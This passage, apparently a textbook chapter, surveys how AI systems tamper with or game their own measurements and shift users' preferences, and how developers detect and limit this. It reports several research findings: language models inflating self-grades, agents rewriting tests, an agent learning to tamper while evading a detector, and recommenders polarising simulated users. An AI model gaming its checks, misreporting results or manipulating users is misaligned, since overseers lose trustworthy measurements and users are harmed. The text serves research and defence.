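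Disagreement doesn't help when the system itself writes the only measurement. In the self-grading experiment described earlier, Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

The researchers compared the model's grades that set its reward with grades that didn't affect it. They also ran a control condition in which the model gave no grade and an outside score set its reward.

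When Llama's grades determined its reward on the summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought the model was almost perfect, when it was about a quarter as accurate as the control.

Accuracy here means word overlap with a reference summary, and even good summaries score well below 1 on that measure. Part of the gap between grades and accuracy may come from comparing two different scales, which could help explain why the models seemed so overconfident on summaries even when their grades didn't count. The drop from 0.20 to 0.05 isn't affected, because both scores are on the same scale.

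Inflation was smaller on tasks with clear answers. For film reviews, the models' grades for their own work exceeded their accuracy by about 0.20 when those grades set the reward. When the grades didn't set the reward, the models overrated themselves little or not at all on reviews and arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that honest work on an ambiguous task earns less at first, which makes a guaranteed high grade more attractive.

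Mistral got about 75% of the arithmetic right but inflated its own grades, so an auditor who finds that a system is competent should still check what it reports. These results come from small models with an unusually easy way to cheat. Africa and Ting also warn that removing the grade from the reward may not be enough for a more capable model, which might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

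### Checks the system cannot write to

Tampering that leaves no trace in the measurements may still be visible in the agent's actions. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, changed its procedures after studying how agents can cheat on evaluations, and it advises evaluators to review the transcripts. Such reviews also reveal accidental faults in tools and tasks. In the Countdown-Code puzzle described earlier, models sometimes rewrote the check and sometimes the target number, and the recorded result was a pass. A reviewer who compared both files with the originals would have caught either change.

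A separate measurement is stronger evidence if the agent can't write to it. For the coding agent, a tester can copy the finished source files to a clean machine, restore the original tests and run them there. This undoes any edits to the test files, but the agent's code runs during the tests and could still report a false exit status. To avoid relying on that status, the tester can have a separate program send inputs to the agent's code and check the outputs.

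Adding more measurements helps only if no single action can alter them all. Two test suites that run in the same process are close to the "always together" column above, even if the tests themselves are very different. In an incentive diagram, a variable with arrows to several measurements is a point where they can all fail at once.

Random audits can catch tampering that analysis of the ordinary readings would miss. *SciCheck* (2026) studies a human version of the problem, in which someone fabricates part of an AI training run by adding realistic noise to their own genuine statistics. Detectors given only the submitted statistics ranked a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, barely better than chance. On two networks, one of these detectors ranked a run with mislabelled training data as more suspicious than an honest one at least 98% of the time.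 *SciCheck* therefore relies on spot-checks of randomly chosen parts of the run.

The arithmetic of random audits is simple. If a share s of the apparent successes are fake and an audit always recognises a fake, the chance that n random audits miss them all is approximately

(1 − s)ⁿ

If 10% of runs contain faked measurements, auditing ten runs at random will miss all the fakes about 35% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 29 audits, or 299 if only 1% of runs contain fakes. The auditor should choose the runs after they finish, so that the agent can't behave differently in the ones that will be audited.

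Some audits should also happen much later. A training score usually has to arrive soon after the action, within about a week by Roger and colleagues' estimate, so it covers only short-term results. A later audit can check whether a repaired program still works or whether the money is still in the account.

The developer can then compare reported with audited success. Suppose 900 of 1,000 runs report success, and an audit of 100 of these finds 12 fakes. The best estimate is that about 790 runs really succeeded, give or take roughly 60. If the audit had found no fakes, as many as 3% of the reported successes could still be fake. Repeating this comparison during training helps because it can show reported success rising while audited success stays flat, which is the pattern Africa and Ting saw in the summaries.

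Tampering, weak tests and unintentional overconfidence can all produce a gap, so the auditor has to examine the failed cases to find the cause.

A probe can help audits find more fakes by directing them to suspicious runs. With the bell curves used above and a 1% rate of fakes, 100 random audits would find one fake on average. Auditing 100 runs flagged by a probe that scores 0.93 would find about three. With a probe that scores 0.985, 100 audits would find about 11, if it flags that many runs. Some audits should still be random, because a probe trained on partial tampering may never flag runs in which every sensor changed together.

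## Measuring a system's effect on its own future data

A system can change the world it measures while its measurements stay accurate. For example, a recommender can make its users easier to predict. Auditing the measurements won't reveal this influence, so a tester has to compare what happens with the system to what would have happened without it.

A prediction is performative when it changes the distribution of the data it is later judged on. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the outcome it forecasts less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes both effects in hospitals, where a model's forecast of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment and so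 fulfil the forecast, whereas a forecast of readmission may prompt follow-up care that prevents it.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

Let θ be a model's parameters, D(θ) the distribution of data that appears once people use the model, and ℓ the loss. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data it helps to bring about:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data. Ordinary retraining collects data under the current model, fits a new model to them, deploys it and repeats, without accounting for the new model's effect on the data. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it induces gives back the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which measures each model on the data it induces. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste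 et al., 2026) notes that a developer can confirm stability by checking one model, but confirming optimality requires knowing how deploying every other model would change the data.

Suppose an event happens with probability 0.5 + 0.3q when the published forecast is q, and the loss is squared error. This is a special case of a biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues. If the first forecast is 0.5, the event happens 65% of the time. Retraining moves the forecast to 0.65, which raises the frequency to 69.5%. The next two forecasts are 0.695 and 0.709. The forecasts converge to the solution of q = 0.5 + 0.3q, which is about 0.714. That forecast is calibrated, since the event then happens about 71.4% of the time.

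A forecaster that takes its own influence into account minimises

L(q) = p(1 − p) + (p − q)² = 0.5 − 0.7q + 0.4q²

which is lowest at q = 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. The event then happens with probability 0.7625, so the forecast is about 11 points too high, yet the loss is lower:

| | Stable forecast | Optimal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, q | 0.714 | 0.875 |
| True probability, p | 0.714 | 0.7625 |
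| Loss from the event's uncertainty, p(1 − p) | 0.204 | 0.181 |
| Loss from the forecast's error, (p − q)² | 0 | 0.013 |
| Total loss | 0.204 | 0.194 |

The forecaster gains by being wrong. Its exaggeration adds 0.013 to the loss but makes the event more predictable, which saves 0.023.

The derivative shows where the incentive comes from:

dL/dq = 2(q − p) + 0.3(1 − 2q)

Retraining follows only the first term, because it treats p as fixed. The second term favours forecasts that push the event towards certainty. Setting the whole derivative to zero gives q − p = 0.3(q − 0.5), so at this strength of influence the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by at most 15 percentage points. A self-negating forecast produces the opposite distortion. If p = 0.8 − 0.3q, the stable forecast is 0.615, but the best-scoring forecast is 0.594, which leads the event to happen 62.2% of the time. The best-scoring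 forecast slightly understates the risk because a lower forecast makes the event more likely and therefore easier to predict.

### Calibrated forecasts that still change the outcome

Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that it rewards honest probabilities when forecasts cannot affect what they predict. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) ask whether another proper rule would reward honesty when forecasts do have an effect. They show that with two outcomes, a designer can make the best-scoring forecast as accurate as desired, but the rule must then penalize the same small misreport vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can achieve this accuracy for every influence of a given strength. In their simulations of 948 random linear influences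 on events with five outcomes, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true distribution averaged 0.10.

Retraining avoids this dishonesty because it holds the outcome fixed while it chooses the forecast, but it still influences the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example, publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% makes the actual probability of a run equal to the forecast. If we apply retraining to their formula, forecasts that start below 60% settle at 10%, and those that start above 60% settle at 90%. Both final forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have the same expected squared error of 0.09, although a run is nine times as likely under the second.

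A calibration check can therefore catch a forecaster that misreports to steer events. In the worked example, about 200 forecasts would usually reveal the gap between 87.5% and 76%. But the check cannot show how much an honest forecaster changes the world. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the point more generally by constructing predictors that shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

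### How an outer training loop can exploit the influence

The earlier account of population-based training suggested that copying the best learners over the worst can favour systems that influence their own future data. This could happen even if retraining ignores that influence and the systems are not designed to plan ahead. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* provides a practical test for this. The paper calls an incentive *hidden* when acting on it would improve the score but the training method does not lead the system to do so.

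In the test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets an average reward of 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. The designers want an agent that considers only its current reward, so an agent passes if it defects. Cooperation stands for any action that gives up some reward now to make later inputs more favourable.

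Ordinary training almost always produced agents that passed. Adding population-based training as an outer loop often produced agents that cooperated, especially with larger populations and more frequent copying, even though the reward function and the inner learning rule stayed the same. A second test showed the same pattern for prediction. A model had to predict two random quantities that both averaged zero, and an inaccurate prediction of one made the other less variable at the next step. Large populations with an outer loop learned to make the inaccurate prediction.

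The incentive can also be exposed without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, a simple learner that optimized only for immediate reward came to cooperate most of the time. Because it usually repeated its last action, most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had already cooperated, when rewards were higher. So it credited the current action with a benefit that the previous one had caused. This happened only with a particular starting condition, and without it the learner always defected.

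The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, trains several learners in parallel copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperates still gives up 0.5, but the next learner to enter that copy receives the extra 1. Because selection compares the learners with one another, cooperation now puts a learner at a disadvantage. Swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with ten learners and copying at every step.

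Swapping did not work in the researchers' simulated news service, which had ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers used the service more when the top article suited them. The recommender only had to predict clicks. Population-based training made it accurate sooner, but also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Once accuracy passed about 60%, these changes were larger than those caused by equally accurate recommenders trained without the population-based method. Swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes, and when used without population-based training, it mainly slowed learning. The researchers think swapping is unsuitable here because the copies drift apart, so a learner may need to behave differently in each one.

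The influence on readers is built into the simulation, so the results don't measure how strongly real news services affect people. They do show that changing the training procedure can make a system exploit influence it already had. A developer can run the same comparison on a small task where influencing later inputs improves the system's score. The developer should test the entire procedure, including any selection among finished versions, and then repeat the test without that selection. If only the full procedure produces the behaviour, selection is responsible. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the real environment may offer easier ways to gain from influence.

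### Recommenders that shift their users' preferences

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender to maximise clicks over a session of 30 political articles, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for each. They assumed that articles from the opposing side make partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side. This assumption simplifies a finding from studies of real social media users.

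The recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of a session identifying the user's politics. It then showed mostly articles from the opposing side, which the user rarely clicked but which made the user more partisan. It devoted the second half to articles the user now preferred. For example, a strongly left-wing user starts by clicking 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Replacing eight left-wing articles with right-wing ones loses about 2.4 clicks. If this raised the user's left-wing click rate to the simulation's maximum of 75%, the next 15 left-wing articles would bring in 5.25 extra clicks. The recommender did not use this strategy on centrists, whose preferences it could not usefully change.

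A much simpler policy earned similar rewards by recommending sources at random for the first third of the session and then staying with the most-clicked one. A policy could therefore score well without polarising users, but training repeatedly produced policies that polarised them.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also propose a way to distinguish exploitation from incidental influence. They compare the learned policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two ever recommend different things in the same situation, the system is exploiting its influence. In a simulator, a developer can remove this effect and train again. Random variation between runs also produces differences, so each version needs several runs. Some training objectives use a similar idea to ignore chosen causal paths.

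Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measure how far preferences move. They represent each simulated user's preferences as a direction and score every chosen item by how well it matches. Users with some preferences choose less randomly, so a recommender gets more engagement by moving people towards those preferences. The researchers compare a short-sighted recommender, which considers only the next choice, with ones trained to maximise engagement over the whole session:

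| Match between chosen items and... | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The preferences users would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement, but its items had almost no value when judged by the users' original preferences. The short-horizon one shifted preferences in the same direction but by less, so limiting a system's horizon reduces its influence without removing it. The penalty, which rewarded matches with the other two sets of preferences, greatly reduced the shift but cut engagement by about 30% compared with the unpenalised long-horizon version.

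Nobody can observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices and predict how they would change under a new recommender. The model ranked the long-horizon policies correctly. But it underestimated the shift caused by the unpenalised policy, which changed preferences the most. It estimated that policy's score against original preferences at 1.28, when the true score was −0.08. A forecast like this could help a team reject a recommender before launch, but the team would still need to measure the effects of any recommender it launched.

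Both of these studies used simulated users, but there is also evidence from deployed systems. Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which changing what real people saw altered their behaviour, mood or beliefs. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* cites a Facebook study which found that the ranking algorithm affected how alike the posts in people's feeds were almost as much as their choice of friends did. These findings make the simulations' assumptions more plausible, but they do not show that training taught a deployed recommender to change preferences for later gain. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence occurs in practice.

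### Separating the system's influence from outside change

A shift after launch is poor evidence of influence, since users' interests also follow elections, seasons and fashions. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data as a mixture:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)·D(θ) + α_t·P_t

D(θ) is the part that responds to the model, P_t is the part that changes for outside reasons, and α_t is the outside part's share at time t.

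In the forecasting example, suppose the outside share is 20%, and the event's probability in that part rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the forecast stays the same, the overall probability rises by 8 percentage points. If the forecaster retrains, it raises its forecast in response, which makes the event more likely still. The stable forecast then rises 10.5 points, from 0.658 to 0.763. The outside change directly causes 8 of those points, and the forecaster's response adds the other 2.5. Comparing the stable forecasts before and after would show only the total.

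Watching whether retraining settles down doesn't help measure a model's influence on its data either. Lee and Zrnic prove that retraining approaches the current stable point faster when the outside part of the data has a larger share, but that point moves whenever the outside part does. They tested this with credit data from 30,000 people, using a mathematical model of how people would change their finances to get better scores. When the outside part was constant, retraining did better if that part kept a large share, but when it changed at random, retraining did better if its share shrank quickly. A model may therefore keep changing only because it is following outside events, or stop changing while it still has a large influence.

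Running two models on randomly chosen halves of the population at the same time solves the problem, because both halves experience the same outside change:

D_t(θ₁) − D_t(θ₂) = (1 − α_t)·[ D(θ₁) − D(θ₂) ]

P_t cancels out, so any remaining difference comes from the models. Lee and Zrnic analyse a similar two-model method, but their purpose is to find the performatively optimal model, which in the worked example would be the forecaster that predicts 0.875. A team that wants only to measure influence should therefore keep the results of the comparison out of the training objective.

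Data from before the launch are not a substitute. In *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025) prove that a classifier can learn from such data alone if its developer knows the form of its predictions' influence on outcomes, for example that a pessimistic diagnosis raises the chance of illness by a known amount. They also show that this is impossible if the influence can take any form.

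A small pilot can mislead too. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the pilot group, the wider population or both react to predictions. In the worst case, the pilot group fulfils the predictions and the population negates them. For example, a few drivers in a pilot can avoid a predicted traffic jam without affecting the roads much, but if every driver takes the suggested detour, the detour jams. Rodemann and colleagues also find that the more a system changes a population, the weaker the guarantees about what it can learn from that population. They illustrate these guarantees with real German records of job seekers from 1975 to 2017, but the pilot, in which job centres test a new model, is hypothetical.

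### A randomised hold-out

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) separates two quantities that a test might measure. The *deployment effect* compares outcomes with and without the system, and the *retraining effect* compares outcomes before and after an update. At a stable point, the retraining effect is close to zero, while the deployment effect can be of any size. A hold-out, a randomly chosen group that does not receive the system, measures the deployment effect. For a recommender, it could work like this:

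1. Before launch, assign users at random to the recommender or to a comparison, such as random or chronological order.
2. Keep the groups separate for as long as a change in preferences might take to build up. If the comparison is another trained model, retrain each model only on its own group's data, since pooled data would carry one model's influence into the other.
3. At regular intervals, show a sample from each group the same varied menu and record what they choose. Clicks in normal use are not comparable, because the groups see different items.
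4. Compare the groups' choices on the same date.

Suppose that at the start, 40% of users choose a political video from the common menu. A year later, 52% of users with the recommender do so, compared with 47% of the hold-out. Outside events account for 7 points of the 12-point rise and the recommender for 5. If 95,000 users with the recommender and 5,000 in the hold-out see the menu, the margin of error on the recommender's 5 points is about 1.4 points.

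This comparison measures the recommender's influence, but not whether training led the recommender to exploit it. A third group could use a short-sighted version of the recommender, or one trained without selection among versions. If the short-sighted version moves the figure by 1 point and the full one by 5, the longer horizon probably accounts for the other 4 points.

With a published forecast, the tester can vary the number people see. If one group sees 0.65 and another sees 0.75, the event in the worked example happens 69.5% of the time in the first group and 72.5% in the second. Dividing the 3-point difference in outcomes by the 10-point difference in forecasts recovers the influence of 0.3. Reliably detecting a difference this small takes about 3,600 people per group. Showing forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 instead would take only about 220 per group, but it would mislead people far more.

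All of this assumes that treating one group does not affect the other. Drivers without a navigation app still sit in the traffic that its users create, so a comparison of individual drivers could find no difference even if the app had changed every journey in the city. The tester has to randomise whole cities instead, or switch the app on and off on random days. This takes far more data, because people in the same city have similar outcomes. With 1,000 people per city and a correlation of 0.01 between their outcomes, the test needs about 11 times as many people as one that randomises individuals.

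When withholding a system could harm people, the developer can give the comparison group an older version or launch the system in different places in a random order. Having no comparison group can also be harmful. Suppose a hospital's model gives some patients a 40% risk of readmission, the hospital arranges follow-up care, and only 25% return. Without a comparison group, the model would look badly calibrated, and retraining would lower these patients' risk scores, perhaps enough that the hospital would stop the care that was keeping them well. If 40% of a comparison group without follow-up care returned, that would show that the forecast was accurate and the care was working. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* cites a real case of the same problem. Asthma patients had a lower predicted risk of pneumonia because they had already been receiving more aggressive treatment,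 and a hospital that relied on the prediction might have treated them less.

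## Limiting the objective's influence on a channel

A developer who knows how training could distort a channel can often design the system to limit the distortion from the start. The right constraint depends on the channel. Freezing an image encoder can stop the objective from changing it, but won't stop an agent from editing its own tests.

### Training perception without the task

The most direct constraint is to keep the task's gradient out of the channel. *Perception Learning* (Sanyal, 2025) proposes this for encoders, the networks that turn raw sensor data into an internal code. The encoder learns from signals that need no task labels. For example, training can pull together the codes for one scene under different lighting while keeping the codes for different scenes apart. The part that makes decisions then learns from the encoder's output, but no gradient flows back from it to the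 encoder. The return G from the earlier formulas therefore no longer appears in the encoder's gradient, so training doesn't reinforce a misleading code that happens to score well.

Sanyal proves that this separation need not reduce performance. Suppose some variations in the input, such as lighting, never affect the right answer, and let T be what remains of the input when we ignore them. If T contains everything the task needs, and the encoder gives each value of T its own code, the best achievable task loss is as low as with the raw input. Further training doesn't change that loss if it keeps those codes distinct.

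This guarantee is modest because it assumes the encoder has already kept what matters. Sanyal gives no experiments showing that label-free training would achieve this, and describes how it can fail. An encoder trained to ignore 180° rotations gives a 6 and a 9 the same code. If the developer of the earlier shelf robot trained its encoder to ignore mirror reflections, the arm could no longer distinguish left from right and would score ½ however long it trained.

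An encoder trained without the task objective may also waste limited capacity. In the four-state world, both bits carry the same amount of information, so training a one-bit channel only to preserve information does not favour the bit the task requires. Separate training therefore suits a large image encoder better than a short note. One compromise is to freeze the encoder and train a small adapter between it and the policy. The adapter can specialise, and an auditor can still read the encoder's full output.

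Blocking the gradient does not control where the system looks. If the encoder keeps learning from views that the policy selects, the objective still influences it through its training data. Training the encoder on a fixed set of recordings and then freezing it avoids this.

### Training one channel for several tasks

If a channel has to learn from tasks, training it on several very different tasks can preserve more facts, as the simulations with multiple goals suggested. The developer can also turn an auditor's question into a training task.

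In the earlier case, a person is at the door in 1% of episodes. Knowing whether someone is there is worth 0.002 points per episode and takes about 0.08 bits. With a penalty of 0.05 points per bit, the signal loses 0.004 points, so the best channel omits it. If every episode also includes a question about whether anyone is at the door, with w points for a correct answer, always answering "no" is right 99% of the time. The signal therefore adds only 0.01w, and w must exceed about 0.2 for the best channel to include it. If the developer adds episodes until a person appears in 10% of them, a w of about 0.035 is enough.

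The extra tasks need labels and use some of the channel's capacity, and someone still has to anticipate what an auditor will ask.

### Rewarding a model of the world

Neither approach removes the incentive to alter a reward sensor. To remove it, the developer has to change the objective or the agent's access. These changes are easier to compare in a simplified version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, where the agent can either push the only diamond into the goal area or cover its camera view with four fake diamonds and then look at the goal area. An ordinary reward counts the diamonds in view, so delivering the real diamond scores 1 and showing the fakes scores 4.

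Hibbard proposes computing the reward from the agent's model of the world, which the agent infers from its past actions and observations. When the agent has just added the fakes, its model still shows the goal area as empty, so faking scores 0, while delivering the diamond scores 1.

Such an agent may even have a reason to keep its sensors accurate. In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent scores by matching a hidden on-off variable that it has to infer from other readings. The world follows a repeating pattern, with a 1% chance of a break at each step. If the agent overwrote its readings, it would miss these breaks, and its confidence about the hidden variable would drift towards 50%. In a fully predictable world, the agent would no longer have this reason to keep its sensors accurate once it had learned the pattern. Hibbard supports the approach with two examples but gives no general proof.

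In practice, it is difficult to find "a diamond in the goal area" inside a model that the agent has learned. Everitt and colleagues point out that one version of a model might represent 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If training changes the model but not the reward function that reads it, the reward could favour the opposite behaviour. An agent that anticipates this may have a reason to resist updates to its model. It has no such reason if it plans as though its current model will stay in use.

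The model must also keep track of the real diamond. Training it to predict observations rewards this only if the diamond could affect what the agent sees later. In the original grid it could, because adding a fifth fake clears the view. If the fakes were permanent and covered everything, the model could stop tracking the diamond without predicting any worse.

Rewarding the model's beliefs protects the reward function's input, but the agent could still rewrite the function. Everitt and colleagues propose judging all future outcomes by the current function, so that the agent gains nothing directly from a later rewrite. In their grid example with incorrect initial settings, an agent that considers how a correction would change its later actions avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that ignores this effect does not avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds as intended.

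### Requiring the reward signal to match beliefs about the user

Everitt and Hutter use the reward signal as evidence of what the user wants, rather than as the goal itself. This alone does not prevent tampering. Suppose a chess program assigns a two-thirds probability to the user valuing a loss at −1 and a one-third probability to the user valuing it at 1, while a draw is worth 0 either way. The program can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report 1. It would then treat the report as proof that the user wanted it to lose, so it would expect losing to be worth 1.

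Their solution is to restrict which actions the agent may take. Let B(r | s) be the agent's probability that the signal will read r in state s, and C(r | s) its probability that the user really values s at r. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. If the program loses and rigs the sensor, B gives a reading of 1 a probability of 100%, but C gives it only one-third, so the rule forbids the action. An honest loss is worth −⅓ on average, so the program prefers the draw.

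In the diamond grid, suppose the agent thinks a delivered diamond has a 90% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of being worth −1. Delivering it passes the check and has an expected value of 0.8. The rule forbids faking because the agent expects the signal to read 4 afterward, although it knows that an empty goal area is worth 0 in either case.

The method's main attraction is that the developer does not have to list the ways to tamper. Everitt and Hutter tested the method in a toy world with 20 states. An ordinary agent always chose a state in which the sensor falsely reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the rule limited the constrained agent to states in which the sensor was accurate.

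The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also requires B and C to agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and it is an open question how to ensure this in general. The check can also miss some distortions. For example, if the agent thinks 1 and −1 are equally likely, a fault that swaps them leaves B unchanged, although the agent gains nothing by causing it.

### Ignoring gains that pass through the channel

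In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call some parts of the world *delicate*, such as a user's political views. It is hard to specify what these parts should be like, and deliberately changing them can easily do harm. A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate part. To calculate it, the developer predicts how the delicate part would have developed by default and scores the agent's action as if that had happened.

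In the diamond grid, the delicate part is whatever covers the camera. If the default is a clear view, delivering the diamond scores 1 and faking it scores 0.

Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point. A short one earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. The path-specific objective scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, so the short route is worth nothing and the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the agent updates that assumption and takes the short route.

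This flexibility can be a weakness in a measurement channel. Suppose the default is the camera's current state and an accident has already covered the view with fakes. The agent then sees four diamonds whatever it does, so it has no reason to deliver the real one. Using the original clear view as the default avoids this problem.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the simulated news service described earlier, treating readers' interests as delicate. Three ways of setting the default slowed the change in those interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Swapping environments slowed the change at first but eventually led to more change.

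People's interests still shifted, as they did even with random recommendations. Removing the incentive to influence people therefore protects them only if the system's ordinary side effects are harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove. The developer also needs a causal diagram and a way to observe the delicate part. Experiments alone generally cannot identify its effects over several steps, so the developer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

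### Separating feedback from the action taken

An agent that learns from a supervisor's approval can tamper with that approval. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which the policy chooses two actions independently at each step. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other, called the query. Training uses the score only to make the query more or less likely.

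In the diamond grid, suppose the supervisor gives 1 for delivering the diamond and 0 for faking it, but actually faking it adds 4 to the next score. If the agent asks about the action it takes, delivering scores 1 and faking scores 4. With decoupled approval and a policy that chooses each action half the time, tampering adds an average of 2 to both scores. Delivering then averages 3 and faking averages 2, so the difference is still 1, as it would be without tampering. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average policy-gradient update is correct whenever tampering shifts all scores equally.

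This assumption can fail. For example, an agent might send the supervisor a message that makes only messages of that kind look good. If tampering adds 4 only to the feedback on queries about tampering, and the policy tampers with probability p, the addition averages 4p. Training favours tampering once p exceeds ¼. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge the assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suspect the method could still work if such actions are rare enough.

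The method's test environment is a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing the blocks.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
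| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing reward with approval. The approval score already covers later consequences, so the agent picks the action with the best immediate score and has no reason to set up future chances to tamper. Decoupling then removed two-thirds of the remaining tampering. However, the scores came from a network trained on the true reward, which is much better informed than most human supervisors would be. Human feedback would also be expensive, and people would have to judge actions they never see carried out.

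The detector caught every tampered episode from an agent that had not trained against it. The agent that trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector. A developer should therefore probably use a detector to decide whether to release a system, and keep the detector's output out of the reward.

Africa and Ting's self-grading experiment tested a simpler separation in language models by removing the models' grades from the reward. This reduced grade inflation on summaries but did not make the grades accurate.

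The table compares how each method scores the two plans in the diamond grid.

| Method | Deliver the diamond | Add fakes | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 1 | 4 | A reward function |
| Reward from a world model | 1 | 0 | A way to read the model's beliefs |
| Consistency rule | 0.8 | Not allowed | Matching beliefs about the signal and the user |
| Path-specific objective | 1 | 0 | A default course for the camera view |
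| Decoupled approval | 3 | 2 | A supervisor who can judge actions not taken |

### Rewarding useful information

These methods reduce the reward for corrupting a channel but do not necessarily encourage a system to look for useful evidence. In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) reward a search assistant for what each search contributes. They sample answers to a question with and without the retrieved text and group answers that mean the same thing. The probabilities of these groups represent the assistant's beliefs.

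One possible reward is the drop in entropy, a measure of the assistant's uncertainty. This reward can penalize the evidence that an overconfident assistant needs. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure of a wrong answer and only one other answer is possible. It then finds a source that is right 80% of the time.

| The source | Probability of the wrong answer | Entropy reward | Correct-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
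| Contradicts the wrong answer | 80% → 50% | −0.28 bits | +1.32 bits |
| Supports the wrong answer | 80% → 94% | +0.40 bits | −1.77 bits |

The entropy reward favours the source that makes the assistant more confident in its mistake. Hu and colleagues describe negative rewards as desirable because they discourage retrieving documents that "conflict with the reasoning chain". Discouraging retrieval of these documents makes sense if they are misleading, but not if the reasoning is wrong.

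If the assistant's confidence is accurate, consulting this source still increases the entropy reward on average, because the source confirms correct answers more often than it contradicts them. But if the assistant is 80% sure on questions where it is right less than about 35% of the time, consulting the source reduces its average reward. The assistant would then learn to avoid checking the questions on which it is most overconfident.

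For training, Hu and colleagues use the correct-answer reward instead:

reward for a search = log P(correct answer | retrieved text) − log P(correct answer | no retrieved text)

In the same example, this on average favours consulting the source, whether or not the assistant's first answer is right. It requires an answer key and many sampled answers. Hu and colleagues found that 12 samples per condition gave a reasonable estimate.

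The training reward is 1 point for a correct final answer, plus the average reward per search multiplied by a weight. With a 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks was 29.9% with a weight of zero and 34.6% with the best weight, 0.6. Every positive weight helped, but accuracy did not change smoothly with the weight (30.4% at 0.8 and 32.0% at 1.0), so part of the 4.7-point gain could be luck. The experiments did not test whether the trained model looked for evidence against its own answers.

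Their formula could discourage an assistant from looking for counter-evidence. Suppose it makes one search with a gain of 2 and answers correctly. It gets 1 for the answer and a bonus of 0.6 × 2 for the search, a total of 2.2. If it then looks for counter-evidence and finds nothing relevant, its average gain falls to 1 and its total to 1.6. Without a cap, the bonus can also outweigh the reward for a correct answer. Raising the correct answer's probability from 1% to 50% adds 0.6 × ln 50, or about 2.3 points, even if the final answer is wrong.

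### Removing write access

Sometimes the simplest solution is to prevent the agent from altering the channel. In the diamond grid, the developer can put a wall around the tile that creates fakes. For a coding agent, the clean test machine described earlier serves the same purpose. A search agent can have read-only access to the web, so it cannot edit a page and later cite it.

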